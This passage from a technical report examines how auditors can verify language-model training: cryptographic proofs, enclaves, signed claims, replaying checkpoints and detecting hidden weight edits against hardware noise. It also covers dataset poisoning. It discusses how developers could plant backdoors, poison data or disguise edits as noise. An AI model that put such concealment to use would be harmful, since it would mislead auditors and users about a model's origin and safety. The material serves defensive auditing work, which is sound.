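4. The developer merges this proof with the one for all earlier steps. The merged proof shows that the earlier proof was valid and that the new step started from the weights where it ended.
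5. When training ends, an auditor checks a single proof against the commitments.

The proof takes up 1.63 megabytes and an auditor can check it in 130 milliseconds, however many steps the run had.

Such a proof would expose most of the changes that a sample of replayed steps can miss, because it covers every step. If the developer edits the weights after training, they no longer match the last commitment. An edit during the run or an unreported extra step breaks the chain between two commitments.

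But the proof shows only that the weights came from the committed dataset. If the developer keeps the data private and has added poisoned documents, the proof is still valid, and outsiders cannot search the data for them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a partial remedy: auditors can later request calculations on the committed data, and the developer proves that each answer is correct. For example, an auditor could ask whether the data contains a particular passage, but would have to know which passage to look for.

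A developer can also prove that it followed a policy on private data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the developer tags each example with its source, licence and subject. The developer can then prove, for example, that medical examples never exceeded a set share of training, without revealing which examples it used. Hiding the choice of examples added 6.4% to the proving time. Outsiders still have to trust the tags, because the developer writes them.

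A proof for a fully open release doesn't need to keep anything secret, so only its shortness matters. Outsiders can compute the commitment to the data from the published files. They also need to check that the equations match the published training code, because the proof covers only the equations.

### How a short proof can cover a long calculation

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets an auditor verify a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 1 and claims that they add up to 11. It places them at the corners of a square, where x and y are each 0 or 1, and finds a formula that fits all four:

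f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y − 5xy

This gives 2 at (0, 0), 3 at (0, 1), 5 at (1, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), but it also has a value for every other x and y. The check uses those other values:

1. The developer adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 5 + x. The auditor sets x to 0 and then to 1, gets 5 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 11. The auditor then picks a random x, say 4, for which the expression equals 9.
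2. The developer sends f(4, y), which is 14 − 19y. Setting y to 0 and 1 gives 14 and −5, which add up to 9, as they should. The auditor picks a random y, say 3, which gives −43.
3. The developer uses the commitment to prove that f(4, 3) really is −43.

Now suppose the developer falsely claims that the sum is 12. It has to send a false expression in the first round, such as 5 + 2x, which equals 5 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1. This agrees with the true expression only when x is 0. If the auditor picks any other x, the developer has to defend another false number in the next round, and the last step exposes it unless the auditor picks a value in a later round where the false and true expressions agree. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which applies sumcheck to language models, lets the auditor choose from more than 10⁷⁶ numbers, so the chance of picking such a value is negligible.

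With a sum of four numbers, the auditor saves no work. But each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. The developer still has to process every term. In practice, the developer calculates the auditor's random choices from a hash of the messages so far, so no auditor has to be present and anyone can check the proof later.

Square roots and exponentials are hard to write as simple equations, so the developer uses a public table of allowed inputs and outputs and proves that every pair in the calculation appears in the table.

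The proof's equations use whole numbers, so the developer multiplies each value by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 16,384, a weight of 0.1 becomes 1,638. Pythia, OLMo and Apertus were trained in floating point, and the same training in whole numbers would produce slightly different weights. Encoding floating-point rounding in the equations would avoid this, but the proof would take even more computation. A developer who wants to prove its training with a tolerable amount of computation therefore has to plan for it before the run starts, as Gensyn did for exact replay.

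### What proofs of training cost

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step used 16 images and took 15 minutes to prove. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, gave 22 minutes, so both figures appear in later work. At 15 minutes per step, proving Open-1B's 80,957 steps would take 2.3 years, and Open-1B has about 160 times as many weights as VGG-11. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that in any system that proves every step, the developer's work grows with the number of steps.

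Proofs are more practical when only a few weights change. Many developers adapt a finished model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 8, its two small matrices are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and together they have 65,536 weights, which is 256 times fewer.

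*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the predictions, gradient and update were computed correctly for this kind of training, on models with up to 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review that shares an author with *zkLoRA*, reports that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a single A100 GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself.

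Xia and colleagues give several reasons for the slowdown. GPUs are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, so the circuits that make training fast go mostly unused. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with seven billion weights, these values and the related data total about 2.9 terabytes. They fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

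Akgül and colleagues report much faster proofs, at 16.8 seconds per step for LoRA matrices of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. They used sequences of 2,048 tokens and a server with two to four GPUs. The speed is hard to judge because they don't name the model they adapted or the software that generated the proofs. The proofs may have been faster simply because the model was small.

The proofs by Akgül and colleagues reduced model quality only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3% compared with ordinary LoRA training. But the equations in the proofs accept any update within a small error bound, to allow for rounding and approximate functions. Akgül and colleagues say that attempts to exploit these bounds failed.

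For a fully open release, LoRA proofs cover only what happens after the main training. Someone who adapts an OLMo model could prove that the adaptation used a certain dataset, but the proof would not cover how OLMo's own weights were produced. Akgül and colleagues do not claim that their method is ready for training that changes all the weights.

If such training also took 1,000 times as long to prove as to run, proofs would be impractical even for Open-1B. Its month of training would have taken about six days with standard software, so the proof would take about 16 years on the same 48 GPUs. Using more machines would finish the proof sooner but would not reduce the total GPU time.

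### Proving a result instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving training out of the proof. The name zkLLMPoT is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the certificate covers one run of the finished model on text that the auditor chooses:

1. The auditor chooses a score, such as the loss, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
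3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text, so the developer can't adjust the weights to suit it.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and publishes the score, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

Suppose a company says it has trained a model further on biomedical text but keeps the weights secret. In an earlier experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, such training reduced the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could therefore require a loss below 1.1, and a valid certificate would show that the secret weights meet that requirement.

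The auditor would learn nothing about how the company produced those weights. The company could have trained on stolen data, or planted a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the test text, and still obtained the certificate. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's origin or safety.

The proof takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, using 512 tokens of text. These estimates come from timing the main operations separately on made-up numbers and adding up the results, so a complete proof may take longer.

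| Source | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Every step of LoRA training | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every step of LoRA training | Not named | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | One score of the finished model | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds in total (estimated) |

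The certificate adds almost nothing to a fully open release, because anyone with the weights can run the model and calculate the loss. It is more useful when the weights are secret, and might then help show where they came from. Choi and colleagues' memory test needs only the losses of successive checkpoints on chosen text. A developer could, in principle, prove those losses without releasing the checkpoints.

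### Training inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a chip that runs a program in isolation. Its purpose is to prevent everyone, including the machine's owner, from reading or changing the program's data. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of what it ran. Attested training could work like this:

1. The chip hashes the training program as it loads.
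2. The program hashes the data files it reads, trains the model, and hashes the final weights.
3. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published code, data and weights.

The last step works only if the published code has a reproducible build. The training itself need not be reproducible, because nobody has to repeat it.

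*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model on their combined patient records. Each hospital would send encrypted records to the enclave, which would release only the trained model and an attestation of who contributed data and how the training was done. Today, such organisations tend to pool their data on ordinary cloud servers protected by access controls and legal agreements, so they have to trust the cloud provider.

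With an enclave, outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's software instead. Researchers have repeatedly found side channels, ways to work out a chip's secrets from clues such as timing or power use. This is a bigger worry for a model release than for the hospitals, because outsiders are checking the developer, who may have the chip in its own building for months. A developer who extracted the signing key could attest to training that never took place. Renting the machines from a cloud company would make this harder, since the developer would need the company's help to tamper with the hardware.

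An attestation also shows only which program ran, not whether every calculation was correct. If a hardware fault corrupted the weights during training, the chip would still sign the result, but a proof of training would fail verification.

Xia and colleagues note that enclaves are fast compared with proofs. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that enclaves can add a lot of overhead when a program moves large amounts of data, and that training needs special methods to run efficiently in them. Large training runs are especially prone to this overhead because their GPUs exchange gradients at every step.

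Akgül and colleagues measured an overhead of only 3% to 6%, but their enclave protected only the code that prepares the training and selects the data. Training ran outside the enclave, and the gradients and other intermediate values stayed there too. The enclave attested to the code and settings, while a zero-knowledge proof covered the arithmetic. They also used a workstation with one GPU, so their figure is weak evidence of the overhead of protecting a whole run on dozens of GPUs.

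An enclave could be more practical for a smaller job, such as guarding the signing keys of the recorder that Liu and Sharma designed. It would probably protect the keys better than obfuscated code does.

### Signed training claims

The cheapest certificate is a statement that the developer signs. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that every model should come with signed claims about its training, including:

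- the versions and hashes of the datasets, and how the developer sampled from them
- the training scripts and configuration
- the software libraries and their versions
- a hashed summary of the training settings, including the random seeds
- a hashed description of the type of chip and its drivers
- the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and a hash of the finished weights.

The proposal uses two existing tools for securing software. In-toto provides a standard format for statements about how a file was made, and Sigstore links the signature on a statement to an identity such as an email address. The statement includes a hash of the weights, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

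An organisation could then check these claims automatically before using a model, and allow, quarantine or block it. For example, the system would quarantine an unsigned model in a file format that can run hidden code when opened, and record what was missing. The researchers have planned experiments to test this but have not yet reported results.

Signed claims protect users against people who tamper with a model after its release. If somebody uploads an altered copy, its hash won't match the developer's statement. But a dishonest developer can sign a false statement. It could train on a dataset and leave it off the signed list, and every signature and hash would still be valid. The researchers acknowledge that such checks can't rule out backdoors.

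A signature makes a false claim riskier, because it records exactly what the developer said. If an auditor later replays part of the training and gets a different result, the developer can't deny having made the claim. But the auditor can't replay anything without the actual learning rates, seeds and chip types. A hash doesn't reveal these, so the developer would also have to publish them in full.

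## Can ordinary differences between runs hide a deliberate edit?

A dishonest developer who used ordinary training software could blame the effects of an edit on hardware differences. That excuse is more believable when the differences caused by hardware alone are larger, and their size depends mostly on how much of the run the auditor repeats.

### How far honest reruns diverge

Most of the careful measurements come from image classifiers, because researchers can train them hundreds of times. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained ResNet-14, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They fixed every source of randomness, then trained the model again after changing one weight in the first layer by one bit, the smallest change a 32-bit number allows. The two models' accuracy differed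 by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training pictures, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The two ended as different models, though both reached about 90% accuracy.

The researchers trained 100 models, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight. Pairs of these models gave different answers on 10.6% of the test pictures. This was almost as much disagreement as when the researchers instead varied the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice at once (10.7%). A small language model with an older, recurrent design behaved the same way.

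Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, got a similar result by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the changed model disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test pictures, compared with 5.19% for models with entirely different seeds. In shorter runs, changing the weight caused less disagreement (7.0% to 7.5%) than changing the seed (about 8.5%), so a tiny change needs time to reach its full effect.

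Unlike changing one weight at the start, rerunning training on another chip changes the rounding at every step. Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, imitated these rounding differences by multiplying the gradient by an odd number, such as 3, and dividing the learning rate by the same number. This leaves the update mathematically the same but can change its last bit. Their classifier's accuracy then had a standard deviation of 0.16 points between runs. Changing which pictures went into each batch disturbs the gradient about 200 million times as much, but the standard deviation was 0.17 points.

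| Source | Model | Small change | Result | Result with different random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | One bit of one weight | 10.6% disagreement | 10.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen | ResNet-18, ImageNet (a much larger picture collection) | One bit of one weight | 20.6% disagreement | 20.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen | Small recurrent language model | One bit of one weight | 17.7% disagreement | 17.4% |
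| Summers and Dinneen | Simple network, handwritten digits | One bit of one weight | 0.30% disagreement | 0.56% |
| Jordan | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | One weight × 1.001 | 5.14% disagreement | 5.19% |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Last bit of each update | Accuracy varies by 0.16 points | 0.17 points |

In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) measured the noise of a real GPU rather than simulating small disturbances. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 with the same seed and 0.027 with different seeds, and they concluded that GPU noise accounts for about 74% of the variation and dominates the other sources. The 74% is misleading because it is a ratio of standard deviations, whereas the variances of independent sources add. By variance, GPU noise would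 account for about 55%. Even that share means little if a single changed bit produces nearly all the variation on its own, because researchers then can't divide the variation among its causes.

The instability requires a network with at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, none of its test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, and language models have dozens of hidden layers.

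### Language models

Chang and colleagues reran the training of the one-billion-weight DataDecide model with the original seed, and the reruns' weights differed from the original's after the first step. By the end of training, the cosine similarity between a rerun's weights and the original's was 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for models trained from different seeds. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

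Those figures give a rough idea of distance. If two sets of weights have the same length L and a cosine similarity of c, the distance between them is

L × √(2 − 2c)

The distance from the original is 1.33 L for the honest rerun, where c = 0.110, and 1.41 L for an unrelated model, where c is close to 0. The rerun therefore ended about 94% as far from the original as an unrelated model would.

The models' behaviour diverged too. Chang and colleagues gave models the same safety training and measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) worked on them. The success rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies of one base model that saw the safety examples in a different order. The correlation fell to 0.811 between base models from different seeds, and to 0.779 when the training data also differed. The same-seed reruns agreed with the original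 barely more than models from different seeds did.

On this test, a model trained on the right data with a new seed resembles the original only slightly more than a model trained on different data does. This makes it harder for an auditor to check the data by rerunning the recipe and comparing behaviour in detail.

Overall quality varies much less between runs than individual answers do. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 additional training runs in the style of Pythia, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Language modelling performance was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Jordan's classifiers also had steady scores despite giving different answers. After 64 passes through CIFAR-10, their measured accuracy varied by 0.15 points between runs, but most of this came from the limited size of the test set. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply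 of similar pictures would vary by only 0.033 points.

Models from different training runs differ more on unusual inputs. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that their underlying accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches, which looked unlike most of the training pictures. An auditor who looks for suspicious behaviour on rare inputs should therefore expect larger differences there, even between honestly trained models.

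### When small differences grow and when they don't

One measurement seems to contradict the idea that tiny differences between training runs always grow to their full size. Srivastava and colleagues compared ten pairs of models and found that training on different types of GPU produced an average distance of 1.1 between their weights, while training on the data in a different order produced 133.2. If the idea were right, the two distances should have been similar. The models' outputs also differed about 20 times as much when the data order changed as when the GPU type did.

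The researchers don't say which of their two models they used. If it was GPT-2, the result is probably because they started from a finished model and trained it for only about 2,100 steps. If it was ResNet-50, which they trained from random weights, the result is harder to reconcile with the results for the other classifiers. In both models, hardware noise pushed the weights steadily further apart during training.

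Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested directly whether the timing of a change matters:

1. They trained a network up to a chosen step and made two copies.
2. They changed one copy slightly, sometimes by a single weight.
3. They trained both copies to the end with identical data and no other randomness.
4. They measured how far apart the two finished models were.

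One of their measures was the loss barrier. If two models each have a loss of 2.0, but averaging their weights gives a model with a loss of 2.6, the barrier between them is 0.6, which means they have settled in different solutions. Changing one weight early in training reliably produced a barrier, but the same change later did not, and the sensitivity fell quickly as training continued. Networks already trained on other data were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights.

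Some of their changes imitated one extra training step on a random batch, scaled up or down, which is close enough to an unreported step to be useful here. An extra step early in training would lead the run to a different solution, while one late in training would probably leave it near where it would have ended.

Summers and Dinneen found a longer sensitive period. They trained 100 classifiers identically up to some point, then let random choices differ. Even when they waited for 50 of the 500 passes through the data, the final accuracy varied almost as much as with randomness from the start, and this variation shrank only gradually when they waited longer. They kept adding randomness until the end, which is more like the rounding noise that continues throughout a rerun, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change, which is more like a one-time edit.

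### Why a full rerun can't reveal a small edit

Suppose a developer edits the finished weights, and an auditor reruns the recipe and measures the distance between the result and the published model. In the DataDecide example, that distance would be about 1.33 L even without an edit. An edit that moved the weights by 1% of L, in a direction unrelated to the existing difference, would increase the distance by about 0.003%. The auditor has no way to notice this, because distances between unedited models vary far more. In Srivastava and colleagues' measurements, the distance between models trained on differently ordered data varied by about 7% from pair to pair.

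Part of the distance between two separately trained models is also meaningless, because the units within a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes many weights but none of the model's answers. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compared networks after rearranging the units of one to match the other as closely as possible. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the other differences between the networks.

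Comparing the models' answers is no better for finding small edits. If two classifiers trained as published already disagree on one picture in ten, a few more disagreements don't show that a model was edited.

A rerun can still expose omissions large enough to change overall quality, but the auditor needs several reruns to know the range of scores that honest runs produce, and few auditors can afford them. Biderman and colleagues trained only one copy of each Pythia model because they estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million.

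Behaviour can also show which training run a model came from. Chang and colleagues used each model's pattern of responses to the jailbreaks to look for its twin, the model with the same base but a different order of safety examples. They found the right run among 75 every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. A test like this could expose a chat model that didn't come from the base model published with it. It would be much less useful for detecting a small edit to a chat model that did, because the edited model would probably still resemble its twin.

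### A short replay stays close

An auditor can avoid most of the divergence by replaying a short stretch between two published checkpoints, say from step 50,000 to step 50,100. Both runs start from exactly the same numbers, and the noise has only 100 steps to grow. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used this method to detect 3% of additional text in a segment of a small Pythia run.

The noise varies during training and can be large early on. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, a one-bit difference led to an accuracy gap of more than ten points within about 300 steps, or roughly three passes through the pictures. An auditor who replays the first few hundred steps of a run may therefore find large differences that have nothing to do with an edit.

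Replays of later parts of training should usually be more stable. Sun and colleagues found that rounding errors shrank when the learning rate was low enough, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The results of Kwok and colleagues point the same way, but when they trained finished models further on new tasks, language models that had trained for longer beforehand were in some cases less stable.

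To set the tolerance, the auditor has to measure how much honest runs vary on the chips involved. For a 100-step stretch, this takes one or two additional short replays, while measuring the variation between full reruns requires repeating the whole training several times.

Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between two runs does not grow exponentially over training, contrary to what a simple theory of unstable systems predicts. An auditor should therefore measure the noise over the same stretch of training as the test, rather than extrapolate from a shorter one.

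### The point of the edit decides which replay exposes it

A replay tests only whether the published computation leads from one checkpoint to the next, so it can detect an edit only if it starts before the edit and ends after it.

Consider a single weight that honest training raises by 0.010 every 100 steps, with noise of about 0.001 in each replay. Just after step 50,000, the developer secretly adds 0.020 to it and then continues the run as documented. The auditor's replays might look like this:

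| Replay | Starting value | Replayed value | Published value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,900 to 50,000 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| 50,000 to 50,100 | 1.000 | 1.009 | 1.030 | 0.021 |
| 50,100 to 50,200 | 1.030 | 1.041 | 1.040 | 0.001 |

Only the replay that spans the edit shows a gap well above the noise, because the later ones start from the altered weight. A rerun from step 0 also spans the edit, but it might settle in a different solution and reach a value such as −0.35 by step 50,100, and that difference would hide the 0.020.

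An auditor can detect some edits without replaying any training. If the seed gives the same random numbers on every machine, the auditor can regenerate the starting weights and compare them with the published ones. They can also compare the released weights with the final published checkpoint. The files in each pair should be identical, so ordinary differences between runs can't explain a mismatch. But if the developer publishes only the altered version and leaves out the true final checkpoint, the auditor has to replay the last stretch of training.

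The auditor should compare the optimizer state as well as the weights. If someone alters the optimizer's running averages as the developer saves a checkpoint, the weights in that checkpoint are still correct. The replay that ends there would show a difference only in the optimizer state, and the next replay would start from the altered averages and pass.

Frequent checkpoints limit how far the noise can grow and narrow down where something went wrong. Pythia's checkpoints are roughly 1,000 steps apart on average, about ten times as far apart as Open-1B's.

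Replaying every stretch of training takes as much computation as training the model from the beginning, but it provides far better evidence. The auditor gets hundreds of comparisons with little noise instead of one very noisy comparison.

### An edit that is smaller than the noise

Even a short replay leaves some noise, but an edit much smaller than the total noise can still be detectable. The following example is hypothetical and assumes that noise is independent across weights.

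Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights from a language model. An auditor has replayed a stretch and subtracted the replayed matrix from the published one. Honest noise gives each of the 16.8 million entries a random difference with a typical size of s. The total size of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, is

√(4,096 × 4,096 × s²) = 4,096s

Now suppose the developer also added an edit with a total size of 200s. The edit is rank one, meaning that each of its entries is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. It changes one pattern in the matrix's output in response to one pattern in the input. If the edit is spread evenly over the matrix, it changes each weight by only about s/20, so nobody could find it by looking at single weights.

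The auditor can't easily detect the edit from the total size of the difference either. The edit is about 5% as large as the noise, but the two are at right angles, so their squares add and the total rises from 4,096s to only about 4,101s. To notice this, the auditor would have to know the size of the noise in an honest run to within about 0.1%.

The edit stands out when the auditor looks for the direction in which the difference is strongest. Multiply the difference matrix by an input pattern of length 1 and measure the length of the result. The largest result that any such input can produce is the matrix's largest singular value. Independent noise pushes in all directions at once, so no single direction gets very much of it. For a square matrix of this kind, the largest singular value is about

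2 × √4,096 × s = 128s

A rank-one edit of size 200s concentrates all of its change in one direction, well above the largest singular value of about 128s from noise alone. Noise raises the edit's singular value slightly. For an edit of size a × s, with a above 64, a standard formula for random matrices gives a largest singular value of about (a + 4,096/a)s.

| Size of the edit | Total size of the difference | Largest singular value |
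|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4,096s | 128s |
| 100s | 4,097s | 141s |
| 200s | 4,101s | 220s |
| 400s | 4,115s | 410s |

Under these assumptions, the largest singular value varies by less than s between honest replays, so even 141s would clearly indicate something other than noise. An edit below 64s would not raise the value noticeably, so this test would miss it. An auditor who already suspects a particular direction can detect much smaller edits, because independent noise contributes only about s to any direction chosen in advance.

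The test is useful because some common ways of changing a model concentrate the change in a few directions. LoRA can change a matrix only in as many directions as its rank, often 8 or 16. Extra training on very little text also tends to produce a concentrated change, since each token adds a rank-one term to a matrix's gradient. Extra training on a large and varied batch spreads the change over more directions, so the largest singular value of the change could be unremarkable even if its total size were the same.

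### When the assumption fails

Real noise is unlikely to be fully independent across weights. A rounding difference early in the calculation changes the values passed to later layers, and those values affect the gradients of thousands of weights at once. So the difference between two honest gradients is also partly a sum of a few rank-one pieces. If training amplifies some directions more than others, honest noise could easily produce a singular value above 200s, and the auditor would accuse an honest developer.

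There is some evidence that training amplifies small differences unevenly. Sun and colleagues argue that the instabilities they found occur in particular parts of the network and last for a limited time. Kwok and colleagues tested random changes separately from changes in the direction of a training step because sensitivity depends on direction.

Differences between chips can also be systematic. If one chip replaces very small numbers with zero and another keeps them, the same weights may move the same way in every replay. Large differences in a few weights, for example after a hardware fault, would also break the assumption, because a single very large entry is itself a rank-one change.

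The auditor can replace the figure of 128s with a measurement. They replay the stretch on several chips, compute the largest singular values of the differences between those honest replays, and check whether the published checkpoint falls outside their range. None of the experiments above include singular values for honest differences in a language model, so it is unclear how much sensitivity an auditor would lose. The work would take little compute compared with training, and the checkpoints from Pythia and Open-1B would be a good place to start.

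### What noise can conceal

Ordinary differences between full reruns can hide almost any edit that doesn't change the model's overall quality. A short replay is a stricter test, because an edit can stay hidden only if its effect resembles the differences between replays with no edit, in both size and direction. If a developer blames hardware for a larger difference, outsiders can reasonably ask the developer to reproduce it on that hardware.

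It is less clear how much harm a concealed change could do. Srivastava and colleagues argue that GPU differences move the weights much less than data order does, so a client who accepts a model trained on the data in any order should not worry about a trainer manipulating rounding. This is a fair argument for their method, in which the trainer can choose only between two neighbouring rounded values. It doesn't carry over to a check with a tolerance, where a dishonest developer could choose the direction of the change freely. Such a change could affect the model's behaviour more than random noise of the same size, which mostly cancels out.

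Instability also limits what a developer can achieve with a tiny edit early in training. Changing one weight can lead the run to a different solution, but the developer would have to finish the training to find out which one.

A small edit repeated over many stretches is easier to detect by combining the replays than by checking each one separately. If the edit pushes a weight by the same amount in the same direction in each of 100 replayed stretches, the total is 100 times a single push, while independent noise grows to only about 10 times its usual size. After measuring any systematic difference between the chips, the auditor can add the gaps from all the replays and look for a consistent trend.

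A developer could train several models from different seeds and publish the one it prefers, with a complete and accurate record of that run. No replay could reveal the choice, and only the developer would know how many models it had trained. Choosing this way would improve overall quality very little. When Jordan selected the best quarter of his classifiers on one half of the test pictures, they were 0.02 points better than average on the other half. But Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice could matter for particular prompts.

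## Do the published data match the data used?

To replay training, an auditor needs the same text used in the original run. If the text differs even slightly, the resulting weights won't match the developer's, and the auditor can't tell whether the developer edited the weights or only described the data badly. A dishonest developer could then blame the data, just as it could blame the hardware. That excuse is hard to refute if the developer has published only a corpus (a large collection of text), because a corpus doesn't specify which tokens each training step used.

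### Corpora that change after release

Some corpora are published as files to download, and others only as lists of web addresses whose contents every user has to fetch again. Maintainers publish lists when the contents would take up hundreds of terabytes, or when copyright or privacy rules stop them from sharing the contents.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how quickly the files behind such lists of links change or disappear. They mostly studied collections of captioned images, but a list of links to text would have the same problem. They had the original 2018 files of one collection, Conceptual Captions. When they fetched the same 3.3 million addresses again in 2023, 2.9 million still worked, but only 1.1 million returned a file with the same hash. Many of these changes are harmless, since websites often resize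 or re-encode their images, but they still alter the hash. Anyone who wanted the exact 2018 dataset could therefore recover only a third of it.

Linked content can also change when a web domain's registration lapses, because anyone can then buy the domain and serve new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address. They estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already expired.

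To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The researchers returned only error messages and found no evidence that anyone else had carried out the attack.

Fixed snapshots avoid this drift but can preserve malicious edits. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers regular copies of the whole encyclopedia instead. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the copying program would reach an article. An attacker could vandalise the article just before then, and the copy would keep the vandalism even after an editor removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work on 6.5% of English articles. A snapshot is still better for an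 auditor than a list of links, because everyone who downloads it gets the same files, but a matching hash does not show that those files are free of poisoned text.

Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a SHA-256 hash for every item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets added such hashes. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

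Published hashes help only if people check them. Two older collections of face photographs had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could check them. Hashes can also leave out important data. One set released with LAION-5B covered the text of each image's address and caption, but not the image itself. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

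These checks protect an honest developer from an outsider who alters the data. An auditor who does not trust the developer needs the same hashes to hold the developer to one exact set of files.

### From files to training batches

A dataset manifest lists every file with its hash, but the model isn't trained directly on those files. Software first filters the documents, turns them into tokens, mixes the sources, cuts the result into sequences of equal length and shuffles them. Each stage has settings that affect the training batches, so the published record has to include them all.

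| What to record | What can differ without it |
|---|---|
| A hash of every data file | Somebody may have changed a file since training |
| The preprocessing code, its version and settings | A filter may keep different documents |
| The tokenizer | The same text becomes different tokens |
| The mixing weights | Each source supplies a different share of the text |
| The sequence length and the rule for joining documents | The same tokens fall into different sequences |
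| The seed and the shuffling code | The same sequences arrive in a different order |
| The position in the data at each checkpoint | The replay starts from the wrong place |

The rule for joining documents is easy to overlook. Suppose a sequence has four tokens, and the corpus contains a document of three tokens, a₁ to a₃, followed by one of five, b₁ to b₅. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to Ai2's training library, describes several ways to fit them in. One is to join all documents end to end and cut the result:

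(a₁ a₂ a₃ b₁) (b₂ b₃ b₄ b₅)

Another is to start each document in a new sequence and fill the gaps with padding:

(a₁ a₂ a₃ –) (b₁ b₂ b₃ b₄) (b₅ – – –)

The first rule gives two sequences and the second gives three, from exactly the same files.

A seed is useful only with the loader's code, because each loader turns a seed into a data order in its own way. According to NVIDIA's *datasets package*, the loader in the Megatron training software builds its order from the seed, sequence length, chosen part of the data and number of samples. An auditor replaying 100 steps may therefore need to know how many samples the whole run requested. The code in MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.dataset* saves a nominal number of machines alongside the seed and position, so that a run can resume in the same order.

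Filtering can have the same rounding problem as training. Many developers score documents with a small neural network and keep those above a threshold. If the threshold is 3, a document that scores 3.0001 on one chip and 2.9999 on another will be in one rebuilt corpus and missing from the other. The developer can avoid this by publishing the filtered text or the scores, not only the code.

The signed claims that Tan and colleagues propose would cover most of this record, though not the position in the data at each checkpoint.

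### Committing before training

The developer should publicly commit to the record before training starts. It can do this without revealing any data by publishing a single hash of the whole record somewhere that shows the date. When the data come out later, anyone can check them against that hash.

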